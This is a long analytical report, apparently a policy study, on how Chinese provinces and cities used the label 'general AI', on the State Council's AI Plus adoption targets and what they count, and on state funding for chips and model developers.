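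The term general AI appears twice. In the cover notice, officials hoped to create an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI, which closely follows the Politburo's wording of April 2023. The first of the 11 items offers support for research on the basic theory of general AI, alongside AI for science, embodied intelligence and large models for running cities. Neither passage includes a definition or a date, so Shanghai treated general AI as a research topic rather than a goal.

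### What Shanghai offered in 2023

The clearest subsidy was for computing power. A local organisation that rented capacity to develop large models could recover up to 10% of the rent if the capacity was on the city's shared scheduling platform. Companies that installed computing capacity by the end of 2024 and connected it to the platform could receive a reward, and qualifying data centres got priority for energy quotas. Officials also promised awards for major results and help with Shanghai residency registration for specialists in short supply.

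The city asked for little in return. As in Beijing, chatbots that could influence public opinion had to go through the national security assessment, and officials promised to help. The city planned a centre to test models for performance, safety and ethics, and encouraged but did not require developers to use it. But it wanted state-owned companies and public institutions to favour tested models, which gave developers hoping to sell to them a good reason to take part.

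Another Shanghai document from 2023 uses the Politburo's sentence more loosely. The introduction to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023), the economy commission's list of demonstration AI applications, quotes the instruction to attach importance to general AI. The list's first entry covers large models for manufacturing, finance, health care and education, and would make sense even if general AI meant only a good chatbot.

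By the end of 2024, Shanghai had 60 registered large models, and nearly 100 large-model start-ups had moved into a cluster in its Xuhui district, according to the city's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会). It is hard to tell how much the 10% subsidy contributed, since many of these companies would have needed Shanghai's engineers and investors anyway.

### Five branches of general AI

In December 2024 Shanghai's government issued a plan to apply AI across the city, with a target of more than 100 exaflops of intelligent compute by the end of 2025. Three months later the city's economy commission set a target of 200 exaflops by 2027, with over 70% of it "independently controllable", according to Laoyaoba (2025), a Chinese technology news site.

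The commission returned to general AI on 17 April 2025 with a notice on "new-generation general AI". It used a scheme called 揭榜挂帅, in which the government posts a list of problems and teams compete to take them on. The notice named five fields as the new focus of general AI.

- Embodied intelligence covers robots, down to their hands, joints and batteries.
- Scientific intelligence covers models for drug discovery, new materials and weather forecasting.
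- Spatial intelligence is about understanding and generating three-dimensional environments.
- Swarm intelligence (which Johnson translates as "group" intelligence) is about coordinating many agents, such as drones or factory machines.
- Brain-inspired intelligence borrows from neuroscience to cut energy use and to overcome "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

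Language models are not on the list, except as a tool within the scientific branch. In 2023 officials mostly used "general AI" to mean large models, but in 2025 the same commission used it for nearly everything else. Some of the new tasks are only distantly related to AGI, since a better robot battery is useful whether or not the robot is intelligent. The brain-inspired branch is more closely related, because people learn new skills without losing most of their old ones.

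Johnson takes the notice and Xi's remarks to the Politburo that month as a sign that the Party thought breakthroughs in AGI were attainable. The terms of the scheme are little evidence for this. Teams had two years to finish, so they gave goals for 2027 on the application form, but each applicant chose its own goals and tests. Most of the support was introductions to customers, partners and universities. The city offered money only to "especially excellent" projects and did not specify an amount.

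Shanghai offered much more for the use of existing models. In July 2025 the commission announced measures to expand AI applications, with vouchers worth 600 million yuan for computing power, 300 million for models and 100 million for training data. The usual ceiling on the rent subsidy rose from 10% to 30%, and small, young companies could have up to 100% of their rent covered for a year. Within months, after the State Council published its AI Plus opinions in August, the commission invited applications again, this time under the central government's AI Plus label. It aimed for at least 100 breakthroughs in core technology and 200 model applications by the end of 2027.

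### The other provinces and cities

| Place and document or event | Date | Use of "general AI" | Targets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, General AI Platform | May 2021 | In the name | Bring AI into local industry, science and commerce | — |
| Shenzhen, AI action plan for 2023–2024 | May 2023 | Not in the title | Become an "AI pioneer city" | Group of funds totalling 100 billion yuan |
| Shanghai, measures for large models | October 2023 | Cover notice and one research topic | Fast links between computing centres | Up to 10% of computing rent |
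| Anhui, three-year general AI plan | October 2023 | In the title | Enter the "general AI era" first, by 2025 | Fund of at least 20 billion yuan |
| Guangdong, opinions on the general AI industry | November 2023 | In the title | Core industry of 300 billion yuan and 2,000 firms by 2025 | No headline sum |
| Inner Mongolia, Tongzhi Cup | December 2023 | In the contest's full name | — | — |
| Shenzhen, AI action plan for 2025–2026 | March 2025 | In its stated aim | 3,000 firms and 10 unicorns by 2026 | Up to 950 million yuan a year, announced separately |
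| Shanghai, general AI notice | April 2025 | In the title | Projects finished within two years | Only for "especially excellent" projects |

Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, set the most ambitious target. Its *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* aimed to make it the first province to enter the "general AI era" by 2025. Like Beijing's companion plan, it sets a date for general AI without defining what the date refers to. It describes the era only in terms of plentiful computing power, open data, leading models and a large number of companies. The applications it lists include marketing, office work and electric cars. The "first-mover advantage" in the plan's introduction is presumably iFlytek, an Anhui speech-technology company with its own large model.

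The plan also has a more ambitious item on other paths to general AI. It covers brain-inspired and embodied intelligence and the combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and aims for Anhui to lead international research on general AI. The plan also calls for forward-looking work on the safety of new kinds of general AI, which goes a little further than Beijing's English-language measures.

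Two weeks before the deadline, the head of Anhui's science department said at an awards ceremony that the province had paid out 308 million yuan under its two sets of special AI policies and ranked fifth in the country for its AI industry, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025). The newspaper's account of his remarks does not mention the general AI era.

Guangdong, the southern province with China's largest economy, defined success almost entirely by the size of its industry. Its opinions of November 2023 contained 22 measures, and the province also wanted the most computing power in the country by 2025, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. The head of the provincial science department justified the focus on general AI by pointing to Guangdong's economy, industrial base and variety of uses for AI. Tencent News' *How is general AI being established in Guangdong?* (2024)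 puts the core industry at nearly 180 billion yuan in 2023, after growth of about 18%. To reach the target of 300 billion yuan, the industry had to grow about 29% a year for the next two years.

Guangdong's opinions provided for monitoring, early warning and assessment of hazards from general AI and its applications, according to 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper. Xi asked the Politburo for similar systems for AI in April 2025, about 17 months later. The provincial wording may have been ahead of the leadership's, but it appears alongside a plan for an AI anti-fraud platform, so the drafters may have had ordinary hazards in mind.

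The term then faded from the titles of the province's main plans. In 2024 Guangdong issued 45 measures for using AI across industries, with a new target of 440 billion yuan by 2027, according to Chen's *China's Guangdong unveils initiatives to boost AI industry*. In October 2025 it turned to "AI + manufacturing", with a plan centered on electronics, home appliances, cars and robots, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025). In Guangzhou, the provincial capital, the science bureau (广州市科学技术局) drafted *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, which cites the general AI opinions as its basis. Its goals are one computing platform, 10 industrial parks, 100 typical applications and 1,000 important companies.

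Shenzhen, in the same province, left general AI out of its plan's title from the start. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in a June 2023 survey of local policies that the city's 2023 plan came with a group of AI funds totalling 100 billion yuan. The plan for 2025 and 2026 aims to seize the "strategic opportunity" of general AI, according to Laoyaoba, but its headline targets are for companies, unicorns and incubators. Yicai Global's *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector* lists the yearly support as 500 million yuan for developing and training models, 50 million for data, 100 million for applications and up to 300 million for research. These grants and subsidies are small beside the 100 billion yuan, but a government fund's advertised size is not what the city spends, because the fund makes investments and usually includes outside money.

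In December 2023, Johnson writes, the northern region of Inner Mongolia held the first "Tongzhi Cup", a contest for innovative applications of general AI, in Ulanqab, a city with large data centres. Over 120 companies took part, and the organisers launched a centre for combining general AI with industry at the same time. Because the region sells computing power, it has an interest in attracting AI companies whatever its officials think about AGI.

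Wuhan is the exception, because its projects began before the term was fashionable. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces them to May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a Wuhan General AI Platform. In November 2022 Peking University opened an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, as chief scientist. The Wuhan institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of software agents meant to help officials predict the effects of their decisions. Zhu has said it could be used to manage very large cities and monitor people's movements.

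The scientists in Wuhan do seem to mean something close to AGI. They expect an AI that interacts with a realistic environment, and has values built into it, to learn in a way that language models can't. Hannas and colleagues go further and argue that the project is a first step toward a national system. Part of their evidence is an institute's slogan about being based in Wuhan and serving the whole country, but many ambitious Chinese institutes could use a similar slogan. They also cite a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirming state support for the simulator. The passage they quote is about realistic simulations with many agents and doesn't mention Wuhan. It shows that the foundation was interested in the method, but not that this project had national backing.

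### Why the term spread

Local governments' most direct reason to use the term "general AI" was that national programmes included it as a category. In 2023 the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) invited entries for a competition in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. Its *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) normally allowed each province to recommend up to 15 projects in each field. Certain cities with national AI pilot zones, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan, could add three per field outside the quota. Provincial officials therefore had a reason to nominate promising language-model companies under general AI.

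Local governments also compete for companies. Anhui reserved 10% of its planned computing capacity to attract new Chinese makers of computing hardware, and one of the seven working groups for its plan worked only on attracting investment. Anhui also uses the national general AI contest it hosts to attract companies. More than 1,300 teams have entered since the contest moved to the province, over 80% of them from other provinces, and winners can get money if they settle in Anhui. The themes in 2025 included tourism and the metaverse. Over two years, officials counted just over 20 contest projects that had led to something in the province.

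Officials' careers probably matter too, though the evidence is indirect. Anhui's working groups had to report every month, and the province promised public commendation for people and units that did well. It also planned to award the title of "general AI demonstration city" to places with good results. Officials can earn this kind of credit for the number of companies and applications, without anyone having to judge whether the AI is general.

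Changing a project's label takes almost no effort. Shanghai's 2025 application form has five boxes under the heading "new-generation general AI", and a robotics company can tick the first without changing its work. A serious research group also loses nothing by ticking it.

### What 9.75 million yuan bought in Shanghai

In April 2025 Shanghai's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a call for basic research on "general AI large models". It offered 500,000 yuan per project in the fields it described first, such as self-learning robots. In October the commission listed the 21 selected projects, which were to run for one year each and receive a total of 9.75 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars).

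| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Learning from experience, long-range planning and memory | 6 |
| Robot handling by force, touch and sight | 2 |
| Understanding long or live video | 2 |
| Better training data | 2 |
| Scientific reasoning, including one project on Chinese medicine | 2 |
| Diagnosis of brain disease | 1 |
| Tracing or detecting AI-generated content | 3 |
| Policy studies and tracking of new technology | 3 |

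The grouping is approximate, but it doesn't suggest that the AGI label is meaningless. The six projects in the first row address real weaknesses of current systems, and a laboratory trying to build AGI would work on the same problems. Most of the others are normal university AI research that would fit under many headings. The label fits the last row least well, where one grant pays for a study of how to manage and evaluate the programme itself.

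Another theme of the call is the "autonomous evolution" of models, a phrase much like the one in Beijing's 2026 measures on agents. In the call, it is described as models adapting to changing conditions through continual learning, updated knowledge and feedback. The brain disease project is one of those under this theme.

Half a million yuan pays for a small university team and some computing time, but not for training a large model. Shanghai set aside about 60 times as much for computing vouchers in the same year. The comparison is incomplete, because this was a first batch of grants and the laboratory has other money. But if the city had expected basic research to produce AGI soon, it probably would not have spread so little money over so many small projects.

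### Pilot projects or borrowed labels

Johnson sees a deliberate system in which the centre set the direction, local governments served as testbeds, and their results prepared the way for AGI to become national strategy. Hannas and colleagues similarly write that Chinese technology programmes usually begin with local demonstrations. The centre does choose places to experiment, as it did with the national AI pilot zones. Wuhan's platform and the Beijing institute also existed before the Politburo mentioned general AI, so neither can have been a response to that mention.

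The order of events after April 2023 fits imitation better. Anhui and Guangdong put "general AI" in their policy titles within seven months. Guangdong dropped it from the titles of its next main plans, and Shanghai's economy commission switched from general AI to AI Plus as soon as the State Council had. Anhui kept the term longer, issuing a second version of its general AI policies in August 2025. That version offers successful applications 20% of their development costs, up to one million yuan, according to Taibo's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025).

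A true pilot would also need some way for the central government to learn from it, such as comparing results between cities. None of these plans has a test for general AI that would allow such a comparison. Much of Shanghai's list of five branches came from the central government, since the State Council had already listed swarm and brain-inspired intelligence in 2017. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also puts embodied and swarm intelligence next to general AI, but that overlap doesn't show that it copied Shanghai. The pilot reading is more convincing for practical tools, such as cheaper computing and shared data, which cities do seem to have tested.

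Xi himself complained about the duplication at a meeting on urban development in July 2025. He said that new local projects were always "artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles" and asked whether every province should be developing them. The *People's Daily* put the remarks on its front page, and *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, linked them to worries about overcapacity and falling prices. Two years earlier, experts in the Huanqiu survey had warned against a rush into AI and duplicate construction.

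If the central government had given each province a role in a plan for general AI, Xi would have had less reason to ask the question. The leadership may let many places try and then cut back, in which case the rebuke was the first step in cutting back. But six weeks after the rebuke, the State Council told every province to spread the use of AI. A province can follow both instructions by using AI without building an AI industry. Local officials don't seem to have drawn this distinction. Chongqing's plan of July 2026, a year after the rebuke, still has a target for the size of its core AI industry.

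## AI Plus: national targets for putting AI to use

China has set national deadlines for the use of AI but not for general AI. The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and never use the term general AI. Several analysts take the programme as a sign that Chinese policy puts applications first. Johnson thinks it is half of a strategy whose other half is AGI. Which view is right depends partly on what officials are counting, and the round numbers in the targets make that look clearer than it is.

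### From a slogan to a programme

Premier Li Qiang's work report of March 2024 was the first to include AI Plus, according to the state broadcaster China Media Group. Li mentioned it in a passage on the digital economy and gave no details. In 2025 he promised to continue it and named some of the intended products, including smart electric cars, AI phones and computers, and robots. The State Council's opinions followed a little over five months later.

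In March 2026 Li set the goal of creating "new forms" of smart economy and speeding up the spread of new-generation smart devices and agents, as quoted by China Electronics News. Ma (2026), in *Toward a smart economy*, notes that the smart economy goal was new to the work report and takes it as a signal that AI in China was moving beyond the laboratory. The State Council had used the same words (智能经济 and 新形态) half a year earlier, in the opening paragraph of the Chinese text of the opinions. So the premier introduced the AI Plus slogan, cabinet officials added the details, and some of their language then appeared in the premier's report.

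The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) coordinates AI Plus. In an explainer quoted in Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, the NDRC presented the programme as a new way to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Trivium adds that China faces a shrinking workforce and trade tensions. Those problems would give planners a reason to want AI in factories by 2027 whether or not AGI ever arrived.

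### Six fields and eight kinds of support

| Field | Some of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, shared datasets, a faster route from discovery to product |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and service; farm robots; "AI-native" companies |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, home devices and wearables; assistants and companionship apps |
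| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, training in AI skills, care for the elderly |
| Governance | Automated paperwork, disaster warnings, public security, monitoring of online information |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the UN |

The only percentage targets are for devices and agents, over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. None of the six fields has its own numerical target. The 2027 goals also include "broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields. The 2035 goal of a fully smart economy and society has no measure.

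The second half of the opinions covers support under eight headings: models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open source, skilled people, funding and law, and security. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, calls the suggestions on matters such as data and computing power "pretty vague" and says they largely rehash existing policy. That seems fair for most of them, but a few are more specific. The State Council asks officials to release copyrighted material from publicly funded projects so that developers can train on it lawfully. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributions to open-source software. It also wants rules that tolerate failed trials, and several national "pilot bases" where companies can develop and test AI for a particular industry before selling it. Chongqing has one of these bases, for recruitment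 and other personnel services.

The State Council left the details for each sector to the ministries. For example, eight central bodies signed the follow-up document for manufacturing, which CSET dates to 25 December 2025.

### What the 70% and 90% count

The Chinese wording is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, or roughly "the rate of spread of new-generation smart devices, agents and other such applications". CSET's English version omits 等应用 ("and other such applications"), which leaves the list open-ended, so a statistician could add almost any AI product to it. Sheehan's version, "AI devices, agents and applications", is closer. CSET also translates 普及率 as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, although the Chinese uses the same term for both years.

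The range of devices is also broad. The State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Someone who replaces a broken phone with an AI phone might count towards the target without ever using its AI.

More importantly, the State Council doesn't say what the 70% is a percentage of. The headline of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, treats the 90% figure as a share of the economy, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, repeats the claim a year later. Nothing in the Chinese text supports it. If 90% of people owned a smart device, that wouldn't mean AI was in 90% of the economy. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

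The figure could be a share of people. Some evidence for this comes from an annex to a national plan for 5G, the mobile network standard, which uses the same term as the AI Plus opinions, 普及率, for individuals. The annex defines it as 5G phone users divided by the national population and sets a target of 85%. For companies it uses a different term, 渗透率, defined as the share of large and medium industrial firms that use 5G in their operations, with a target of 45%. The annex also defines a 5G user as someone whom phone companies' billing systems record as using the network. The AI Plus opinions have no comparable definition.

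But the target seems too high to be a share of the whole population. Only 80.1% of people in China were online at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). For 90% of the population to use smart devices and agents by 2030, more people would have to use them than now use the internet. Perhaps the drafters meant 90% of internet users, new devices or companies. Or they may have picked two ambitious round numbers without deciding how to measure them, which happens in Chinese plans and elsewhere.

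An office that had to report a figure tomorrow would have roughly these choices.

| What it could count | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 42.8% of the population, December 2025 | Not the same as using agents |
| Manufacturers that use AI | Over 30%, end of 2025 | One small project may be enough |
| AI computers as a share of all computers made | 19.4% in Chongqing | Production in one city, not ownership or use |
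| Text and other data that models process | About 10 trillion tokens a day, early 2025 | A volume, so it can't reach 70% |

The ministries now have a better basis for counting devices. In 2026, China Electronics News reports, the industry ministry and other agencies introduced national standards (GB/Z 177—2026) that define AI devices, sort them into levels and specify tests for them. An office could choose to count only devices above a certain level. Agents are harder to count, because people can run dozens of them, and the count would also have to give some weight to a company's single agent for sorting invoices.

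Chongqing's documents suggest that a year after the opinions, nobody had settled how to measure adoption. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan of July 2026 sets a 2030 goal of 90%, but its indicator table has only a dash for 2025. The city marks the goal as "expected", not binding, and promises to build a system of statistics for the smart economy in line with national arrangements. Its earlier plan, from December 2025, had promised adoption above 70% by 2026, although the city had published no starting figure.

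Chongqing's other indicators show how much the figures depend on definitions. A draft of the 2026 plan, the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, puts the number of AI companies in the city in 2025 at 89, and the final plan puts it at 392. The number of high-quality datasets for the same year is 340 in the draft and 85 in the final plan. The draft's 2030 target was 50 billion yuan for the core AI industry, while the final plan's is 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "smart economy", a wider group. Officials may have had good reasons for each change, but if the baseline for a past year can change fourfold between a draft and a final plan, a city could probably find a definition under which it reaches 70%.

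### Progress by the middle of 2026

The best official figure on use comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the national surveys of internet users. It counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. That was 42.8% of the population, a rise of 25.2 percentage points. The same percentage-point rise in 2026 would bring the share to 68% by the end of the year, so the 2027 target looks easy to meet on this measure.

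The measure is loose, however. According to China Innovation Watch, it includes anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months, even to ask a chatbot a single question. The Taipei Times (2025) argued, about an earlier figure of 515 million for June 2025, that the number of users matters less than what they do with the technology. Private counts also differ from the official one. The engineer Wu Hequan cited a figure of 570 million users for May 2025 from the data company QuestMobile, in a speech reported by China Electronics News (2025). The token figure in the table above also comes from Wu, who said it had grown a hundredfold in a year. Token counts show how heavily people use AI, which user counts don't show, and Chongqing plans to build a system for monitoring tokens.

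*China steps up AI growth, governance* (China Daily, 2026) reports July 2026 figures from the industry ministry. The core AI industry had over 6,200 companies and was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, already above the State Council's 2017 goal of 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The ministry also put the share of manufacturers using AI at over 30%.

A research institute under the same ministry estimated revenue for a wider group, the core industries of the smart economy, at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 2 trillion in 2023 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). The institute's 2025 figure is about four times the ministry's, though both are described as covering "core" industries.

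The planning minister, Zheng Shanjie, projected that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, a figure that belongs to this wider kind of count. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) converts it to $1.45 trillion. China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, according to the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). Figures for the size of an industry usually add up companies' sales, while GDP excludes what companies buy from each other, so the projection does not mean that AI will make up 7% of the economy. If Zheng was counting the same things as the research institute, his projection implies growth of about 16% a year, compared with more than 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. He was therefore either cautious or counting something narrower.

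Effects on the economy are harder to find in the statistics. The statistics bureau's index of "new drivers" of growth rose 12.5% in 2025, and the bureau's newspaper, China Information News (2026), lists AI Plus among the reasons. But the index also covers areas such as online business and high-tech manufacturing, and it does not measure AI use.

Companies also appear less ready to adopt AI than the user numbers suggest. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Most companies that want a strong model or an agent will rent it through a cloud service, so low cloud use probably slows adoption more than any shortage of good models does.

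### How officials expect use to improve the technology

Chinese officials have reasons to promote the use of AI even if their goal is better AI. They expect people and companies that use AI to generate data, pay for services and buy chips, and developers to use the data, revenue and chip demand to improve models and hardware. The State Council states part of this reasoning in the science section, which includes the goal of "demand for new applications eliciting S&T [science and technology] innovation breakthroughs".

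Data is the part analysts discuss most. CAICT argues that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, lets models keep improving in real environments, so a model used in many factories has more to learn from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes two versions of this process. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release open models, developers around the world adopt and adapt them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots that run on AI produce data that competitors can't easily get, and developers use it to improve the next models. Luong thinks American chip controls mainly affect the digital loop, because they restrict training but do little to limit data from China's factories.

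Chongqing's draft plan describes tokens as the link between technical supply and commercial demand, since companies can use them to meter, price and trade AI. The State Council asks for breakthroughs in chip design together with the software that makes chips usable. Programmers write for chips that many customers have, but customers want good software before they buy. Government targets for AI use can help Chinese chips start to build the large market they need to attract good software. Chongqing's draft also set a binding goal that at least 60% of core AI hardware and software be domestic by 2030, but the final plan doesn't include it. Perhaps the city doubted that it could meet the goal, or preferred not to publish the number.

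A weakness of this mechanism is that the benefits of use do not automatically reach model developers. A factory that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers sends the developer neither data nor money. The State Council seems aware of this, since it encouraged officials to explore paying for data according to the value it adds and sharing revenue, but it offered no settled scheme.

It is also unclear how far this kind of data leads towards AGI. Records from a car plant should make a better robot welder, but they may not make a model that reasons better about law or mathematics. Luong's argument doesn't depend on that broader improvement, because Luong claims that China could gain an industrial advantage even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks.

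### Whether AI Plus is a substitute for AGI or half of the effort

The text of the opinions strongly supports the view that policy puts applications first. Every percentage in them is about use, and the ministry in charge runs economic planning. The opinions do not mention general AI. Only one of the 14 measures is about improving models, and under it officials are also to improve "interactive experiences" for users. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing is steering its companies towards adoption and AI in physical products, while American companies pursue AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same priority in the Five-Year Plan.

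Johnson objects that this misses how the parts fit together. In his account, the Party wants frontier breakthroughs so that it controls general intelligence at home, and diffusion because that brings growth and political legitimacy. He calls the two "inseparable pillars" and says the opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

Some of his evidence is poor. He writes that the State Council wants AI-native companies whose operating logic is rooted in general intelligence, but the State Council wrote only that this logic is based on AI. The adoption targets are also weak evidence for "applied AGI", since a smart watch might count towards them.

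The opinions contain better support for him, which he doesn't quote. The State Council asks for basic theoretical research, exploration of several technical paths, and new model architectures. It wants "unconventional approaches" to training leading researchers, and encouragement for people who explore AI's "uncharted territories". It also tells officials to accelerate breakthroughs in ultra-large computing clusters, which are mainly useful for training very large models. In the Five-Year Plan seven months later, officials were only to study whether to build such clusters. Most of these measures would be unnecessary if the government only wanted chatbots for hospitals and schools.

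Johnson is right that the State Council did not choose use over research, but he goes too far when he treats the two as equal halves, or the research half as a pursuit of AGI. The research measures have no dates, no numbers and no stated aim of human-level ability. The State Council has set dates for research before, as in 2017, when it called for major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. So the difficulty of scheduling breakthroughs and the programme's focus on use don't fully explain why these measures have no dates.

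Chongqing's 2026 plan covers both AI research and use. Under the plan, the city's General AI Research Institute is to work on AI that generalises across fields, learns and evolves on its own, and makes decisions driven by values. This sounds much closer to AGI than to applications such as customer-service bots. However, none of the plan's 13 indicators measures progress towards general AI. Three cover research and innovation, and they count platforms, incubators and leading scientists. Another covers conferences and exhibitions. The only two binding indicators limit illegal content in training data and model output.

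The draft of that plan also includes a rare official statement about the order in which AI will develop. It describes AI as developing rapidly from large models to agents, then embodied intelligence, then robots, and finally general AI. By general AI the drafters evidently meant something beyond today's products, and they put it after the robots that the city hopes to sell by 2030, without giving a year. One city's planning office doesn't speak for the central government, and the final version omits the passage. But the passage fits well with the national documents, in which officials expect to spread AI through the economy first and to reach general AI at some later, unstated point.

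This focus on putting AI to use is limited evidence of what China's leaders believe about AGI, because they may have had few alternatives. Brookings attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to American chip controls and smaller budgets, and Luong leaves open whether the approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips to race for it would begin with use, just as one that doubted AGI would. The measure on ultra-large clusters slightly supports the explanation that China wants AGI but lacks the chips.

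## State money, computing power and restrictions

The Chinese state has put far more money into making chips than into the companies that train AI models. Its AI Plus targets do not show whether officials favour the use of AI because they doubt that AGI is near or because they lack the chips to pursue it. Spending is a rough test of this. Most published figures give the size of funds that can take a decade or more to spend, and officials rarely disclose what the funds bought.

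### The funds and what they buy

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is the state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts its first round at 138.7 billion yuan, its second (2019) at 204 billion and its third (2024) at 344 billion. The three total about 687 billion yuan.

The industry and finance ministries set up a separate fund for AI in January 2025. Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that it has 60 billion yuan for such projects. This total overlaps with the Big Fund's. An investment commentary, 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), identifies the Big Fund's third round as the AI fund's only limited partner, an investor that supplies money but leaves decisions to a manager. The main national AI fund is therefore in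 effect part of the chip fund, and took about a sixth of its latest round.

Other pools of money are larger or broader. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes a venture capital guidance fund that the planning minister announced in March 2025. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Oct 31* (2025) covers a fund launched by state-owned companies under the central government. The source for the Bank of China's programme is ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI.

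| Source of money | Size | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, three rounds | 687 billion yuan | Since 2014 | Investment in chipmakers and their suppliers, plus the AI fund's money |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 13 years from 2025 | Shares in AI companies |
| Central state companies' fund | 51 billion yuan | From October 2025 | Strategic industries, including AI and aerospace |
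| Venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion | 20 years from 2025 | Advanced technology in general, with money from local governments and private firms |
| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion yuan | Five years from 2025 | Loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI supply chain |

The two largest figures are the least informative about AGI. The guidance fund covers many technologies, and the Bank of China's money can go to drones, biomanufacturing and new materials as long as the project involves AI. The bank's chairman did name computing centres in the country's eight designated hubs as a priority, which is close to model training. But these centres also run ordinary cloud services and models that are already trained, and the bank gave no separate sum for them.

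Local governments add much more. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, estimates that central and local government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. According to ChinaTalk, nearly a quarter of such funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category that includes chipmakers. If the two figures describe roughly the same money, these firms received over $200 billion.

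### What reaches the model developers

The best evidence on frontier models, the most capable of their time, is the national AI fund's investments. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's technology department, said the fund had invested in a number of good projects but did not name them. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three publicly known direct investments, all in developers of large models.

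- The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan.
- It joined a round that valued Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, at $35 billion. Its own contribution is not public.
- It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of Kuaishou.

The two investments with published sums are small. DeepSeek's round raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to The Information, so the state fund supplied about 2% of it and holds about 0.28% of the company. The investment looks more like a show of support, or a way to stay close to a successful company, than a plan to fund AGI. It also fits poorly with the fund's stated purpose of backing early-stage projects.

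After 21 months, 战投观察 could trace about 5.4 billion yuan of the fund's spending, or 9% of its capital. The companies it found include iFlytek, a maker of four-legged robots and a security firm. Its breakdown of two other state-backed funds showed a similar pattern. Of 36 AI companies in a fund that the internet regulator and the finance ministry launched in 2017, 13 make AI chips and six develop large models. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, grouped 21 companies from its own fund into an AI "fleet", of which 11 work on applications, six on computing power and four on models. These are counts of companies, and one stake in a model developer may cost more than several in chip start-ups.

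Local money leans further towards applications. Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan fund, for example, is meant to make the city a centre for industry-specific models (Song 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*). City subsidies for computing power help companies train models, but they are small. Shanghai's 2025 vouchers were worth 600 million yuan.

The visible national stakes in model developers are worth a few billion yuan, compared with hundreds of billions for chips. Even that overstates what the state pays for training, since companies can also spend investors' money on salaries or on running their models for customers. Probably no one outside the government has an accurate figure for state-funded frontier training, and the government may not have one either.

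### Comparison with American spending

Four private companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have together announced about $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. They plan to spend most of it on data centres and chips. Much of that capacity will serve customers who use existing models, so the total isn't a budget for AGI.

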